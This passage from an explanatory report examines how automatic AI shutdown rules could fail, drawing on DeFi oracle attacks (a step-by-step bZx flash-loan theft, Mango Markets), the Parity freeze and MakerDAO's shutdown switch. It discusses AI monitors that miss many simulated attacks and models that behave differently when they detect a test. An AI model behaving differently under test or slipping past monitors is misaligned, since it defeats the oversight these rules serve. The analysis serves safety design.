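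Repair has lagged behind detection and exploitation. In *CyberChainBench*, published in June, Huang and colleagues tested the same agent on all three tasks. It scored 37.5 percent on detecting flaws, 43.7 percent on exploiting them, at a cost of 2.39 dollars per case, and 23.4 percent on patching them. Its patches blocked the original attack in nearly half the cases, but in about half of those they also broke something legitimate users had been doing. Another agent blocked 98.9 percent of the attacks but preserved normal use in only 1.1 percent of cases. A rule that stops everything is fairly easy to write, but an AI shutdown rule needs to stop the dangerous runs and leave the others alone, which is much closer to patching, the task on which the first agent scored lowest.

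Only 153 of the 541 contracts in that collection were behind a proxy, so nobody could have installed even a good patch on the other 388.

Fixed code is at a growing disadvantage as AI improves. Developers should use the best available AI to search for flaws before release, but the code stays the same afterward, and each new model gives attackers another chance to find one. A rule built into chips in 2026 might have to withstand models from 2032, which its developers can't test it against. OpenAI's Astra, released in September, is already newer than any model in these studies.

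### Cheaper proofs

The best answer to this worry is that a proof doesn't weaken as attackers improve. If somebody has proved that a controller always sends the stop signal when the score exceeds the threshold, no attacker can find an input that prevents it, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

AI has greatly reduced the time and labor needed to produce proofs of this kind. Georges Gonthier and his team took six years, until 2012, to produce a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem, one part of the classification of finite simple groups. The whole classification runs to about 15,000 pages. In October 2026, the company Axiom Math announced in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, had produced a computer-checked version of all of it in 24 days. The agents exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. A month earlier,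 according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a single researcher and dozens of agents had done the same for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

The decision code for a shutdown rule could be short, perhaps a few hundred lines. Given these results, the cost of a proof is a weak reason for making such code permanent without one.

Deciding what to prove is still hard. Mathematicians had agreed for centuries on the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, but there is no comparable statement of when an AI system is dangerous enough to stop. AI can help here too, for example by generating hundreds of odd cases and showing what a draft rule would do in each. Someone still has to look at the hospital case and decide whether the rule gave the right answer. It may therefore make sense to prove the comparison and the stop signal correct and fix them permanently,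 but leave the condition itself open to revision.

### Thresholds that lose their meaning

A rule can also be correct on release and become wrong later, even if no one changes it. For example, a fixed limit on computing allows more capable systems as training becomes more efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year.

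At that rate, a run that uses $C$ operations $t$ years from now produces a model that would take $C \times 3^t$ operations to produce today. For a cap of 10<sup>25</sup>, a figure that regulatory proposals often mention, this gives:

| Years after the cap is set | What a run at the cap is worth in today's operations | Cap that would keep the original meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>25</sup> | 10<sup>25</sup> |
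| 2 | 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10<sup>27</sup> | 4.1 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 8 | 6.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> | 1.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> |

The last row is not very reliable, since the trend could easily change in eight years. But even the shorter periods are a problem because replacing chips takes years. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in controls would become dominant 3.7 to 7.9 years after work on them began. If designers fixed a cap at the start of that work, a run at the cap would by then be worth between about 60 and 6,000 times as much as they had intended. The counter and the comparison would still be correct, but the rule would miss most of the models it was meant to stop.

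One way around this is to write the rule so that the cap automatically falls by a factor of three each year, but this works only if the forecast is right. If the computing needed actually fell by a factor of four each year, the cap would be about four times too loose after five years. If it fell by only a factor of two, the cap would be nearly eight times too strict and would stop runs that nobody considers dangerous.

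Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer to measure the change with a broad set of ability tests, and to adjust the cap whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less computing than the previous best. They reject ability tests as the trigger, but think tests may be good enough to recalibrate it, with a large safety margin. They don't specify which tests to use. Somebody also has to run the tests and enter the new number, so the cap can't be immutable, and a computing threshold is probably the worst thing to fix permanently in a chip.

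### Cryptography that weakens

Offline licensing and Buterin's soft pause both rely on digital signatures, which are useful only as long as nobody can forge them. Relying on them means assuming that nobody will discover a practical way to solve certain hard mathematical problems.

Recent discoveries have tested this assumption. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, presenting results that one of its internal models had found. Lattice cryptography is a family of methods based on problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are adopting these methods because they are meant to withstand quantum computers, which could break many of today's signatures. The Record's *AI "encryption-breaking" discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) reported that one paper describes a new attack and the other three support the security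 of some lattice systems.

The attack is an algorithm for a quantum computer that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, so making the problem larger adds far less work for the attacker than designers would like. In the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that the attack doesn't break the current US standards, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. The panel expects the attack to improve, but still advises organisations to continue moving to these standards. On 3 December, the US standards agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* (2026) that it also remained confident in them.

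Older cryptography may be at greater risk. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026) describes separate, unpublished discoveries about methods now in use. These discoveries led US officials to urge a faster switch to the new standards that week, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

A chip designer who chose ML-DSA today would therefore be following sound official advice, but a permanent choice has to remain sound for the life of the chip. If someone learned to forge the regulator's signature, they could issue themselves licences, and chips designed to stop by default would run indefinitely. The forgery might go unnoticed for a while, since a chip behaves the same with a forged licence as with a real one. Proving the licence-checking code correct wouldn't prevent this, because such a proof normally assumes that the signature is secure.

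Designers can reduce the risk of forgery by having the chip require two signatures based on unrelated mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. They can also let the manufacturer install a new signature scheme later. Petrie's firmware design already allows this, but the chip also uses a signature to verify firmware. The manufacturer would therefore have to make the change before the old scheme failed, because after that a forger could install firmware that removes the licence check.

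## Can the measurements that trigger the rule be trusted?

A shutdown rule with a well-chosen condition and proven code will still do the wrong thing if it receives a wrong number. Blockchain developers call this the oracle problem, because a contract acts on whatever its oracle reports without checking it.

Sometimes the oracle breaks. In June 2019, a faulty feed at Synthetix, a trading platform on Ethereum, reported the Korean won at about 1,000 times its real price. A trading bot made more than a billion dollars in paper profits, and its owner later agreed to reverse the trades. It is harder to guard against someone who pushes the real market price up or down, because an oracle that works perfectly will report that price.

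### How a trader moves a small market

Many exchanges on a blockchain don't match buyers with sellers. Instead, a contract holds a pool of two currencies and trades with anyone who calls it. In the simplest kind, the amounts $x$ and $y$ in the pool must have the same product after every trade as before it, leaving fees aside:

$$x \cdot y = k$$

The price of the first currency, measured in the second, is $P = y/x$. A trader who adds an amount $\Delta x$ of the first currency receives just enough of the second to keep the product at $k$. The new price is then

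$$P' = \frac{k}{(x+\Delta x)^2} = \frac{P}{(1+\Delta x/x)^2}$$

The effect of a trade on the price depends on the trade's size relative to the pool. If a trader doubles the amount of one currency in the pool, that currency's price falls to a quarter of what it was. In a pool a hundred times larger, the same price change takes a hundred times as much money.

In February 2020, a lending platform called bZx relied on a pool that was far too small. It took the price of sUSD, a token meant to be worth one dollar, from two exchanges, Uniswap and Kyber. The Uniswap pool held about half a million dollars in all. Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking the DeFi Ecosystem with Flash Loans for Fun and Profit*, reconstructed what happened on 18 February, when somebody sold 540 ether into it:

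| | Ether in the pool | sUSD in the pool | sUSD per ether |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | 880 | 243,441 | 277 |
| After the sale | 1,420 | about 151,000 | about 106 |

The ether was worth about 153,000 dollars. A similar purchase on Kyber had much the same effect there. On other markets an ether still bought 268 sUSD, so bZx's contracts now valued the token at about two and a half times its real worth.

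### The thefts from bZx

Both purchases were part of a single transaction, which ran as follows:

1. The attacker took a flash loan of 7,500 ether.
2. They spent 900 ether on sUSD at Uniswap and Kyber, which distorted the price on both.
3. They spent another 3,518 ether on sUSD at Synthetix, where the price hadn't moved. They now held 1.1 million sUSD, really worth about 4,100 ether.
4. They gave all of it to bZx as collateral. At the distorted price it appeared to be worth about 10,100 ether, and bZx lent them 6,799.
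5. They repaid the flash loan and kept 2,381 ether, or about 635,000 dollars. They had no reason to repay bZx, whose loan was worth far more than the collateral.

To produce the false reading, the attacker overpaid by about 319 ether on the two small markets. The attacker then borrowed 2,700 ether more than the collateral was worth, and the difference between the two amounts was the profit. An oracle like this is safe only if distorting it costs more than the false reading can earn. bZx did not meet that condition, because it would lend thousands of ether based on a price that a few hundred could distort.

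Three days earlier, an attacker had taken about 350,000 dollars through bZx in a different way. They placed a leveraged bet against ether, mostly with the platform's money. To fill it, bZx sold 5,638 ether into a Uniswap pool that held only 2,818, and received WBTC, a token that tracks bitcoin. It paid about 110 ether for each WBTC when the going rate was under 37. The attacker then sold 112 WBTC, borrowed from another lender, into the same pool at the inflated price. Qin and colleagues found that bZx's code included a check that would have cancelled the bet, but the program didn't invoke it properly. That theft was partly due to a programming error, like the one at The DAO, whereas the weakness on 18 February was bZx's choice of oracle.

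### What the flash loan changed

Rich traders could always move prices in a small market. The attacker on 18 February would have needed about 4,400 ether, or 1.25 million dollars, without a flash loan, but needed only 119 dollars for the transaction fee with one.

They also took almost no risk, since a failed transaction would have cost them only the fee. Nor could another trader step in halfway through to sell into the inflated price, which is how markets usually correct themselves. Qin and colleagues compare this to locking every market involved until the last step is done. (Strictly, these two advantages come from using a single transaction, so a rich attacker could have had them without a loan.)

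They conclude that flash loans "democratize the attack". In a later version of the paper, they put total losses from such attacks at more than 100 million dollars, and *Flashot* (2021) diagrams eight cases besides bZx. Besides moving prices, borrowers could use the money to gain temporary voting power, as a thief later did at a project called Beanstalk.

Aave began advertising flash loans in January 2020, only a month before the bZx thefts. Someone reviewing bZx's oracle in 2019 might reasonably have concluded that only a few wealthy traders could afford to distort it. By February, flash loans had made it possible for anyone, with no change to bZx's code. Someone who writes an AI shutdown rule and picks a measurement because it is expensive to fake is making the same kind of assumption, and someone else's new product can make it false.

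### A bad hour at Compound

Borrowers can lose money to a bad reading even when nobody has shown that an attacker caused it. Compound, a lending protocol similar to Aave, took its prices from Coinbase Pro, a large conventional exchange. On 26 November 2020, Dai, another token meant to be worth a dollar, briefly jumped to about 1.30 dollars on Coinbase Pro while staying much closer to a dollar on most other exchanges.

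People who had borrowed Dai suddenly appeared to owe 30 percent more. A borrower with a comfortable health factor of 1.2 would have fallen to 0.92, because the price of the debt is in the denominator. Liquidators closed about $89 million worth of loans and took the collateral at a discount. The price soon came back down, but the sales were final. The borrowers' only mistake was leaving too thin a margin for a price error they had no reason to expect.

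Compound accepted Coinbase's price only if it was within about 20 percent of an averaged price from Uniswap, and the spike evidently passed this check. A tighter limit might have stopped the spike, but in a real crash it would also have blocked correct prices just when lenders needed them.

### Mango Markets and the courts

Avraham Eisenberg attacked Mango Markets in October 2022 without using a flash loan. Mango was a trading and lending platform on Solana, another blockchain. Eisenberg put about 10 million dollars into two accounts and traded with himself, so that one account held a very large bet that the price of MNGO, Mango's thinly traded token, would rise. He then bought MNGO on the three exchanges that supplied prices to Mango's oracle. The price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Mango's code counted the paper profit on the bet as collateral, and he borrowed about 110 million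 dollars against it. He later returned about 67 million under a deal with Mango's token holders.

Eisenberg openly maintained that what he had done was a "successful and legal trading strategy", according to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*. At his 2024 trial in New York, his lawyer argued that the trades were "fully compliant with Mango Markets contracts", but the jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud, as Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader's Fraud Conviction Undercuts Exchange Code Defense* reported.

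In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought the charges in the wrong district, and he acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud. He reasoned that Mango had no terms of service and that nothing showed that pressing its "borrow" button amounted to a promise to repay. He also reasoned that Eisenberg had not lied about his collateral, because Mango's software, not Eisenberg, had measured the collateral's value.

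This last point is a legal version of the oracle problem. The oracle accurately read the inflated price at which MNGO was trading, but that price was a very poor guide to what Mango's lenders could recover.

Prosecutors have appealed. In a brief filed on 22 December 2025, they argued that "borrow" plainly implies repaying, and that Mango's user guide told borrowers to keep their accounts healthy until they repaid. They also denied that the software made the case special, since banks use programs to approve loans and people at Mango could change or pause its software. The appeal is the latest reported step, so the acquittal stands for now. A defence lawyer in another case, over trades that allegedly tricked bots on Ethereum, has already cited the acquittal to argue that his client had made no promise that he could break, according to DL News' *Court dispatch*.

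The acquittal doesn't go as far as "code is law", however. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the judge didn't let Mango's code excuse Eisenberg's purchases on other exchanges, and assessed them by their effect on the wider market. The oracle got its prices from those exchanges, so the ordinary law against manipulation may still protect a rule's source of data even if the rule's own code permits everything else.

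An AI company could end up in a position like Eisenberg's without lying. Suppose a law shuts down any model that scores above a set threshold, and a developer tests its model half-heartedly, gets a low score and reports it truthfully. Unless the law also specifies how thorough the test must be, prosecutors might have trouble saying which duty the developer broke.

### Slower readings are harder to distort

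Lending protocols have three main defences against distorted prices. The most common is to average the price over time. If somebody multiplies a price by 2.5 for 12 seconds, about the time between two Ethereum blocks, a 30-minute average rises by 1 percent. A price that moves and returns within one transaction doesn't affect the average at all, which rules out the attack of 18 February. To move the average much, an attacker has to keep the price distorted for many minutes while other traders profit by pushing it back.

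However, the average is also slow to reflect a real crash. In the loan used earlier as an example, liquidation starts when ether falls below 2,500 dollars, and lenders lose money below 2,000. Suppose ether drops from 3,000 dollars to 1,900 at once and stays there. A 30-minute average takes nearly 14 minutes to reach 2,500, and until then the contract does not liquidate the loan, even though the collateral no longer covers the debt.

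Using several sources helps if an attacker would have to distort most of them. If a rule takes the median of five prices, for example, two false prices can't push the result outside the range of the three accurate ones. But bZx had two sources and Mango had three, and each time one person moved them all, because every source was a small market in the same token. Adding sources also means waiting longer for the slowest one and deciding what to do when they disagree.

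The crudest defence is to have the oracle ignore any reading that differs too much from the last one or falls outside a preset range. This works well against a spike like Compound's, but it works badly in a real collapse. When the token Luna crashed in May 2022, Chainlink's price feed stopped at a built-in minimum of about ten cents while the market price kept falling towards zero. People deposited nearly worthless Luna with a lender called Venus, borrowed against it at the feed's price and left Venus with losses of more than 11 million dollars.

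All of these give up speed for resistance to manipulation. How much speed a shutdown rule can give up depends on what it measures. A large training run lasts weeks, so a daily total of its computation is fast enough. An AI agent might break into another company's network over a weekend, so a monitor watching it has much less time, and a long average would probably trigger the rule too late to stop the break-in.

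### Who measures an AI system

Outsiders distorted the prices at bZx and Mango. With AI, the party that stands to lose from a shutdown often supplies the reading:

| Trigger | Who produces the reading | Who gains from a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| Count of computation | Developer, data-centre operator or a meter in the chip | Developer, if the count is too low |
| Capability test | Developer, or an outside laboratory that needs the developer's cooperation | Developer, if the score is too low; a rival, if it is too high |
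| Incident report | Developer, users or victims | Developer, if nobody reports; a rival or extortionist, if the report is false |
| Automated monitor | Usually another AI model that the developer runs | Developer, or anyone misusing the system, if the monitor misses something |

Having an outsider do the measuring removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't make the measurements accurate. The four triggers go wrong in different ways.

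### Counts of computation

Al Ramiah and colleagues prefer counts of computation largely because they are objective. They are more objective than the alternatives, but their accuracy depends on how much access whoever does the counting has.

An outsider who can't see inside a data centre has to estimate the total number of operations by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the length of the run and the fraction of that speed the chips actually achieved. Suppose a hypothetical run uses 10,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, for 30 days. If the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed, the total is 1.04 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just over a limit of 10<sup>25</sup>. At 30 percent, it is 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>, well under the limit. The developer knows the true fraction and has a strong incentive to suggest a low one.

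That fraction varies because chips spend time waiting for data. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that memory speed and the connections between chips both affect how much training a cluster can do in practice. They would use these figures in follow-up investigations, but consider them too complex and variable for a trigger. This is sensible, though it means the trigger uses a less informative measurement because it is easier to check.

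A meter in each chip would replace the estimate with a count of operations, and anyone tampering with it would have to attack the hardware. Somebody would still have to decide which operations belong to which model. If an older model writes the training material for a new one, for example, the rule has to specify whether that work counts. Otherwise, two honest people can report different totals from the same meter readings. Even a perfect total gradually becomes a worse guide to what a model can do as training becomes more efficient.

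### Capability tests

Testing what a model can do measures the danger much more directly than counting operations does, but the result is harder to interpret. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that companies' tests at the time were far easier than the tasks they worried about. A model might answer questions about biological weapons but be far from able to guide an amateur through making one. It was therefore reassuring when a model failed an easy test, but a pass was little evidence that the model was dangerous.

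As a remedy, Karnofsky proposed a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, a model might have to guide an amateur through all of a harmless task that is as difficult as making the weapon. Tests that are easier to run would check for skills a model needs to pass the limit eval, so failing one would still be good evidence of safety. If a model passed the limit eval as well, Karnofsky thought developers should assume a strong possibility that the danger was real. They couldn't be certain, because a model that succeeds under controlled conditions may still fail in the real world, but they would have no more practical ways to check.

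This makes sense as a guide for people, but it is awkward for an automatic rule. If a quick test can trigger the rule, it will stop many models that aren't dangerous. If the rule waits for the limit eval, it may wait a long time. Anthropic's randomised trial on weapons, mentioned earlier, took months and didn't settle the question. Developers keep releasing new models in the meantime, so the rule could easily be acting on careful measurements of last year's models.

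Two other errors push scores down. A tester who has too little time, or who gives the model poor tools, will record less than the model can do. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. The bZx case has no equivalent, because the price of sUSD didn't depend on whether anyone was reading it. Averaging across tests doesn't correct for this, since a model that behaves differently in one test may do so in all of them.

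A high score on a capability test is more trustworthy than a low one, because a model can fail for many reasons, but it is hard to complete a long and difficult task by accident, provided the answers weren't in its training data. A shutdown rule could therefore reasonably stop a system that scores high without treating a low score as permission to continue.

### Incident reports

Reports of actual harm don't depend on prediction, but they arrive late. California's 2025 law on advanced AI gives large developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These deadlines are reasonable for an investigation but much too slow for an emergency stop.

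Nobody knows how complete such reports are, because unreported incidents aren't counted. Public collections rely heavily on news stories, so they probably cover dramatic failures in consumer products better than quiet failures inside companies. If a report automatically led to a shutdown, developers would have even more reason to keep quiet or understate what happened. Williams and Freund saw the same incentive in Anthropic's old policy.

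False reports are the opposite risk. Writing a hundred detailed and consistent complaints used to take a lot of work, which gave some protection against organised campaigns. With AI it now takes almost no work, much as flash loans removed the need for capital. Investigators can check the complaints, but then a person decides whether the condition has been met, and the rule is no longer automatic.

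Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary would work out how much of the damage the system caused and how much the people using it caused. This could take longer than the emergency itself.

### Automated monitors

Of these triggers, only monitors are fast enough to stop an AI system during an attack. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. That would have been ample time to respond, but OpenAI built the monitoring after the break-in, when it knew what to look for, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar attack.

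Anthropic has published less flattering figures for the monitoring described in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026. The company ran 40 specially designed simulated attacks through ten monitoring trials. Axios reports that the monitor missed half of the attacks in every trial and caught only eight in every trial. The other 12 must have been caught in some trials and missed in others.

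Axios describes this as catching 50 percent of malicious behaviour, which is true only if one alarm in ten trials counts as a catch. In a real attack, the monitor may get only one pass. The 12 mixed cases each set off the monitor between one and nine times, so the catch rate on a single pass must have been between 23 and 47 percent. The attacks were designed as a hard test, and both models and monitors have advanced since. Still, a rule that relied on this monitor alone would have missed most of them.

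Running the monitor more often would have helped less than one might expect. If each pass had an independent 23 percent chance of catching an attack, only about three of the 40 attacks would have escaped all ten passes. Twenty did, so the monitor was repeatedly missing the same attacks. Ten passes by one monitor are therefore not ten separate sources, just as the two thin sUSD markets in the bZx case were not two separate sources.

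In outside testing, METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several more vulnerabilities, all previously unknown. Some have since been patched.

Anthropic's figures concern missed attacks, but false alarms matter too. Because dangerous behaviour is rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor checks a million sessions a day, of which ten are dangerous. It catches half of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones. Staff then receive about 1,005 alarms a day, of which five are real. They can sort through these if they have time, but an automatic rule would stop every flagged session.

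### Combining several readings

Rule-writers can reduce one kind of error by combining monitors, usually at the price of more of the other. If each monitor misses 30 percent of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless ones, and if their errors are independent, the options compare like this:

| Rule | Dangerous sessions missed | Harmless sessions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 30% | 2% |
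| Two monitors, stop if either objects | 9% | 4% |
| Two monitors, stop only if both object | 51% | 0.04% |
| Three monitors, stop if at least two object | 22% | 0.1% |

The two-out-of-three rule improves on a single monitor in both columns, but the calculation assumes that the monitors fail independently. Anthropic's results give reason not to take that for granted. Three monitors built on the same language model would probably share many blind spots.

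Measurements of different kinds are more likely to fail separately. A meter on the chips, a record of network traffic and an AI model that reads the system's reasoning have little in common, so a trick that defeats one may well leave the others unaffected. They are also harder to combine, because a surge in traffic and a suspicious sentence don't share a scale. Somebody has to choose a threshold for each and decide how many must be crossed to trigger a shutdown. Shutting down when any one is crossed would miss the fewest attacks, but it is practical only where a false alarm does little harm.

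## Can the shutdown itself be set off by mistake or by an attacker?

A false alarm does little harm if people can quickly undo the shutdown, but sometimes they can't undo it at all. The closest precedent for a shutdown function that itself caused the damage is from November 2017, when an outsider called one in code that hundreds of Ethereum wallets shared. The owners have been locked out of more than 500,000 ether ever since.

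### The Parity wallet freeze

Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered a free multisig wallet for storing ether. In July 2017 hackers used a bug in it to steal over $30 million, and Parity deployed a replacement the next day. Proskauer's *When Smart Contracts are Outsmarted* (2017) explains that each new wallet was a small contract that relied on the same much larger contract, the library, for basic functions such as moving ether.

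The library included a setup function, which recorded a wallet's owners, and a kill function, which deleted the contract. When a wallet called the setup function, the code checked the wallet's own records, found owners and changed nothing. But anyone could call the library directly. The code then checked the library's records, which were empty because Parity had never set it up. According to *EIP-XXXX*, a recent proposal to recover the money, any caller could therefore become the library's owner.

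On 6 November, a user of the programming site GitHub known as devops199 did exactly that:

1. They called the setup function and became the library's owner.
2. They called the kill function, and the network deleted the library's code.
3. The wallets kept calling an address that no longer held any code, so a request to move money did nothing.

Sophos quotes Parity's count of 587 affected wallets holding 513,774.16 ether, worth more than $150 million at the time. In the GitHub thread *anyone can kill your contract*, devops199 wrote, "I accidentally killed it." *EIP-XXXX* calls the incident an exploit, while Sophos thinks devops199 mistook the library for an ordinary wallet. Intent did not affect the outcome, because the code checked only whether the caller was the registered owner.

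Parity left the kill function in by oversight. Coin Bureau quotes the company's explanation that it came from an older, audited wallet, where owners could use it to retire a wallet they no longer needed. The function could delete only one contract there, but once programmers had copied it into a shared library, it could disable 587 wallets. Something similar could happen if engineers tested a shutdown function on a single server and later moved it into a component that thousands of servers depend on.

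Parity also had a warning in August, when a GitHub user recommended running the setup function on the library, which would have prevented the freeze. Finance Magnates' *Parity* reports that the company considered the change a "convenience enhancement" and left it for a routine update.

Parity had given the wallets no way to switch to another library, so full recovery required a hard fork. In 2018, *EIP-999* proposed putting a patched library that nobody could claim or kill at the old address. Opponents worried about the precedent and about splitting the network, a vote went against the proposal, and Parity said it had "no intention to split the Ethereum chain", as Brave New Coin reported. Ethereum had accepted a hard fork for The DAO two years earlier, but The DAO held roughly 15 percent of all ether, while the Parity wallets held less than 1 percent. That may be one reason fewer people thought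 this fork was worth the risk.

Later attempts haven't recovered the money either. A draft standard for such requests, on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site, calls them "almost never successful". In November 2025, *Ethereum Fund Recovery Protocol (EFRP)* proposed compensating owners with new tokens backed by voluntary donors. *EIP-XXXX* then proposed a general rule for restoring shared libraries that an outsider had destroyed through a faulty access check, if enough of the affected owners agreed. Its author points out that the owners neither wrote nor controlled the library. One commenter predicted that developers would mostly ignore the proposal because it would set a precedent.

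Programmers still disagree about whether to include such functions. Cloudflare's developer guide *Kill Switches* recommends including one in case a contract has a bug, but also cites the Parity freeze as a warning that kill switches can cause problems of their own. This particular accident can no longer happen on Ethereum. Buterin (2024), in *Next steps in the Purge*, explains that since a 2024 upgrade a contract can delete itself only during the transaction that created it. He attributes the change to simpler software and firmer guarantees for developers, not to the Parity freeze.

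### Black Thursday at MakerDAO

A shutdown can also do needless damage when the alarm is real. When the price of ether crashed in March 2020, the lender MakerDAO's code automatically sold collateral, some of it at a price of zero.

MakerDAO's borrowers lock up ether in accounts called vaults and receive Dai, the dollar token whose price later jumped at Compound. If the ether loses too much value, the code auctions it to bots called keepers to repay the debt, and the borrower gets back whatever is left. In a hypothetical vault with $1,500 of ether and a debt of 1,000 Dai, competing keepers might pay 1,000 Dai for $1,050 of the ether, leaving $450 for the borrower. If the only bid is zero, the bidder gets all the ether, the borrower gets nothing back, and MakerDAO has 1,000 Dai in circulation with no collateral behind it.

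This happened many times on 12 March 2020, known as Black Thursday. Ether lost more than 40 percent of its value, and traders sent so many transactions that the network clogged and fees soared. MakerDAO's *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020) describes what followed. Borrowers normally had an hour to add collateral, but many couldn't get their transactions through in time. The crash set off 4,447 auctions for about 1,200 vaults, and only about four keepers were operating. One had technical trouble for several hours and another ran out of Dai. The other two bid almost nothing and often won because nobody outbid them.

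ForkLog counts 1,462 auctions won by such bids. Glassnode's *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?* values the ether at more than 8 million dollars. MakerDAO fell about 5.4 million Dai short and covered nearly all of that by creating and selling more of its voting token, MKR, at the expense of existing holders.

*Flash Crash for Cash* (2021) treats the event as an attack in which somebody deliberately clogged the network with worthless transactions. MakerDAO didn't find enough evidence to confirm or rule this out. An attacker wasn't necessary, since the crash that triggered the auctions also clogged the network and kept other bidders away.

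The collateral really had lost its value, so these were not false trips. The auctions worked on ordinary days but not when thousands ran at once. An AI shutdown rule could have the same problem. If one hospital loses its AI system, it can call in extra staff or switch to another supplier. If a rule stops every model from a large developer on the same morning, hospitals, banks and power companies will all want the same replacements. A trial on one customer would greatly underestimate the disruption.

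MakerDAO's voters responded by lengthening the auctions to six hours. According to Crowdfund Insider, they also gained the power to suspend auctions immediately. Under the original design, a lone bidder could win at almost any price. A later redesign, which *StableSims* (2022) describes, starts each auction at a high price based on the oracle and lowers it until somebody buys. If the price drops too far, the sale stops until a keeper restarts it.

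### MakerDAO's emergency shutdown

MakerDAO also had a way to shut down the whole system. *The Emergency Shutdown Process for Multi-Collateral Dai (MCD)* says this was meant for hacks, security breaches, long periods of market irrationality and system upgrades. After a shutdown, borrowers and holders of Dai could claim their share of the collateral, although a Dai might be worth somewhat more or less than a dollar.

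Anyone with enough MKR could trigger the shutdown by depositing it in a special contract, which destroyed the tokens on arrival. This let a minority of voters stop the system if the majority turned malicious, and the prospect of losing their tokens discouraged them from doing so lightly. *Emergency Shutdown*, an early guide, gives a threshold of 50,000 MKR.

The threshold had to be high enough to put off people who would profit from a shutdown. An attacker could borrow MKR, sell it, trigger the shutdown, buy the tokens back after the price collapsed and return them to the lender. *Setting the Emergency Shutdown Module (ESM) Threshold*, an analysis based on the market in 2022, estimates that an attacker could borrow up to 110,000 MKR. If the price fell from 1,500 dollars to 75, the trade would earn 156.75 million dollars. The analysis compares this with the cost of the 150,000 MKR then needed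 for a shutdown. The same assumptions give these results for other thresholds:

| Threshold (MKR) | Cost of the destroyed tokens | Attacker's profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | $75 million | +$81.75 million |
| 100,000 | $150 million | +$6.75 million |
| 150,000 | $225 million | −$68.25 million |
| 500,000 | $750 million | −$593.25 million |

The threshold had been 100,000 until shortly before, when voters considered raising it in MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold, MKR Vesting, Adjust the lid Parameter* (2022). On these figures, an attack at the old threshold would have made a small profit. According to the analysis, a government might also not care about the cost, and an attacker could bet against other tokens too.

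The same cost discouraged honest people from triggering the shutdown. Someone who discovered a disastrous bug could either sell their MKR before the news spread or destroy it to protect everyone else. The analysis concludes that selling would probably pay better, and suggests that MakerDAO consider disabling the switch altogether.

Depositing was also risky because other voters could see the deposits. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* (MakerDAO is now called Sky) explains that voters could disarm the switch before the deposits reached the threshold, and that the depositors would still lose their tokens. Malicious voters would have an obvious reason to do this, but honest voters might also do it if they thought the deposits were an attack. Sky therefore advises people planning a shutdown to coordinate first, ideally in a way that hides how much they have committed.

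In November 2024, MakerDAO's *Aave Lido Market USDS DDM Parameters Adjustments, ALLOCATOR-SPARK-A DC-IAM Changes* (2024) proposed raising the amount of MKR needed to trigger the shutdown switch from 300,000 to 500,000. In May 2025, MakerDAO's *MKR-to-SKY Upgrade Phase One, Adding Protego To the Chainlog, Spark Proxy Spell* (2025) proposed disabling the switch by setting that amount "to infinity". Sky now lists the switch as deprecated. The 2025 proposal was part of a move to a new voting token, so it doesn't show that voters had decided the switch was dangerous.

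MakerDAO had meanwhile developed narrower emergency tools. The 2024 proposal included ready-made actions that voters could use without the normal delay. Each did one thing, such as halting auctions or stopping new borrowing, so using one by mistake would do far less damage than closing the whole system. But the majority controls these tools, so they don't protect a minority from malicious voters, which was one of the old switch's main purposes.

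### One true alarm in a hundred

False alarms far outnumber true ones even when a monitor catches nearly every danger, rather than only half of them as in the earlier example of a million daily sessions. Suppose a monitor checks an AI system 10 million times, and the danger is present in one check out of 100,000, or 100 checks in all. If the monitor detects 99 percent of these, it raises 99 true alarms. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the harmless checks, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is true.

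In general, if $p$ is the share of checks in which the danger is present, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the chance $q$ that an alarm is true is

$$q = \frac{pd}{pd+(1-p)f}$$

A 1 percent chance may still be enough to justify a shutdown. Let $H$ be the harm that stopping averts when the alarm is true, after subtracting the cost of the stop, and let $D$ be the cost of a wrongful shutdown. Stopping on an alarm is worthwhile if

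$$qH > (1-q)D$$

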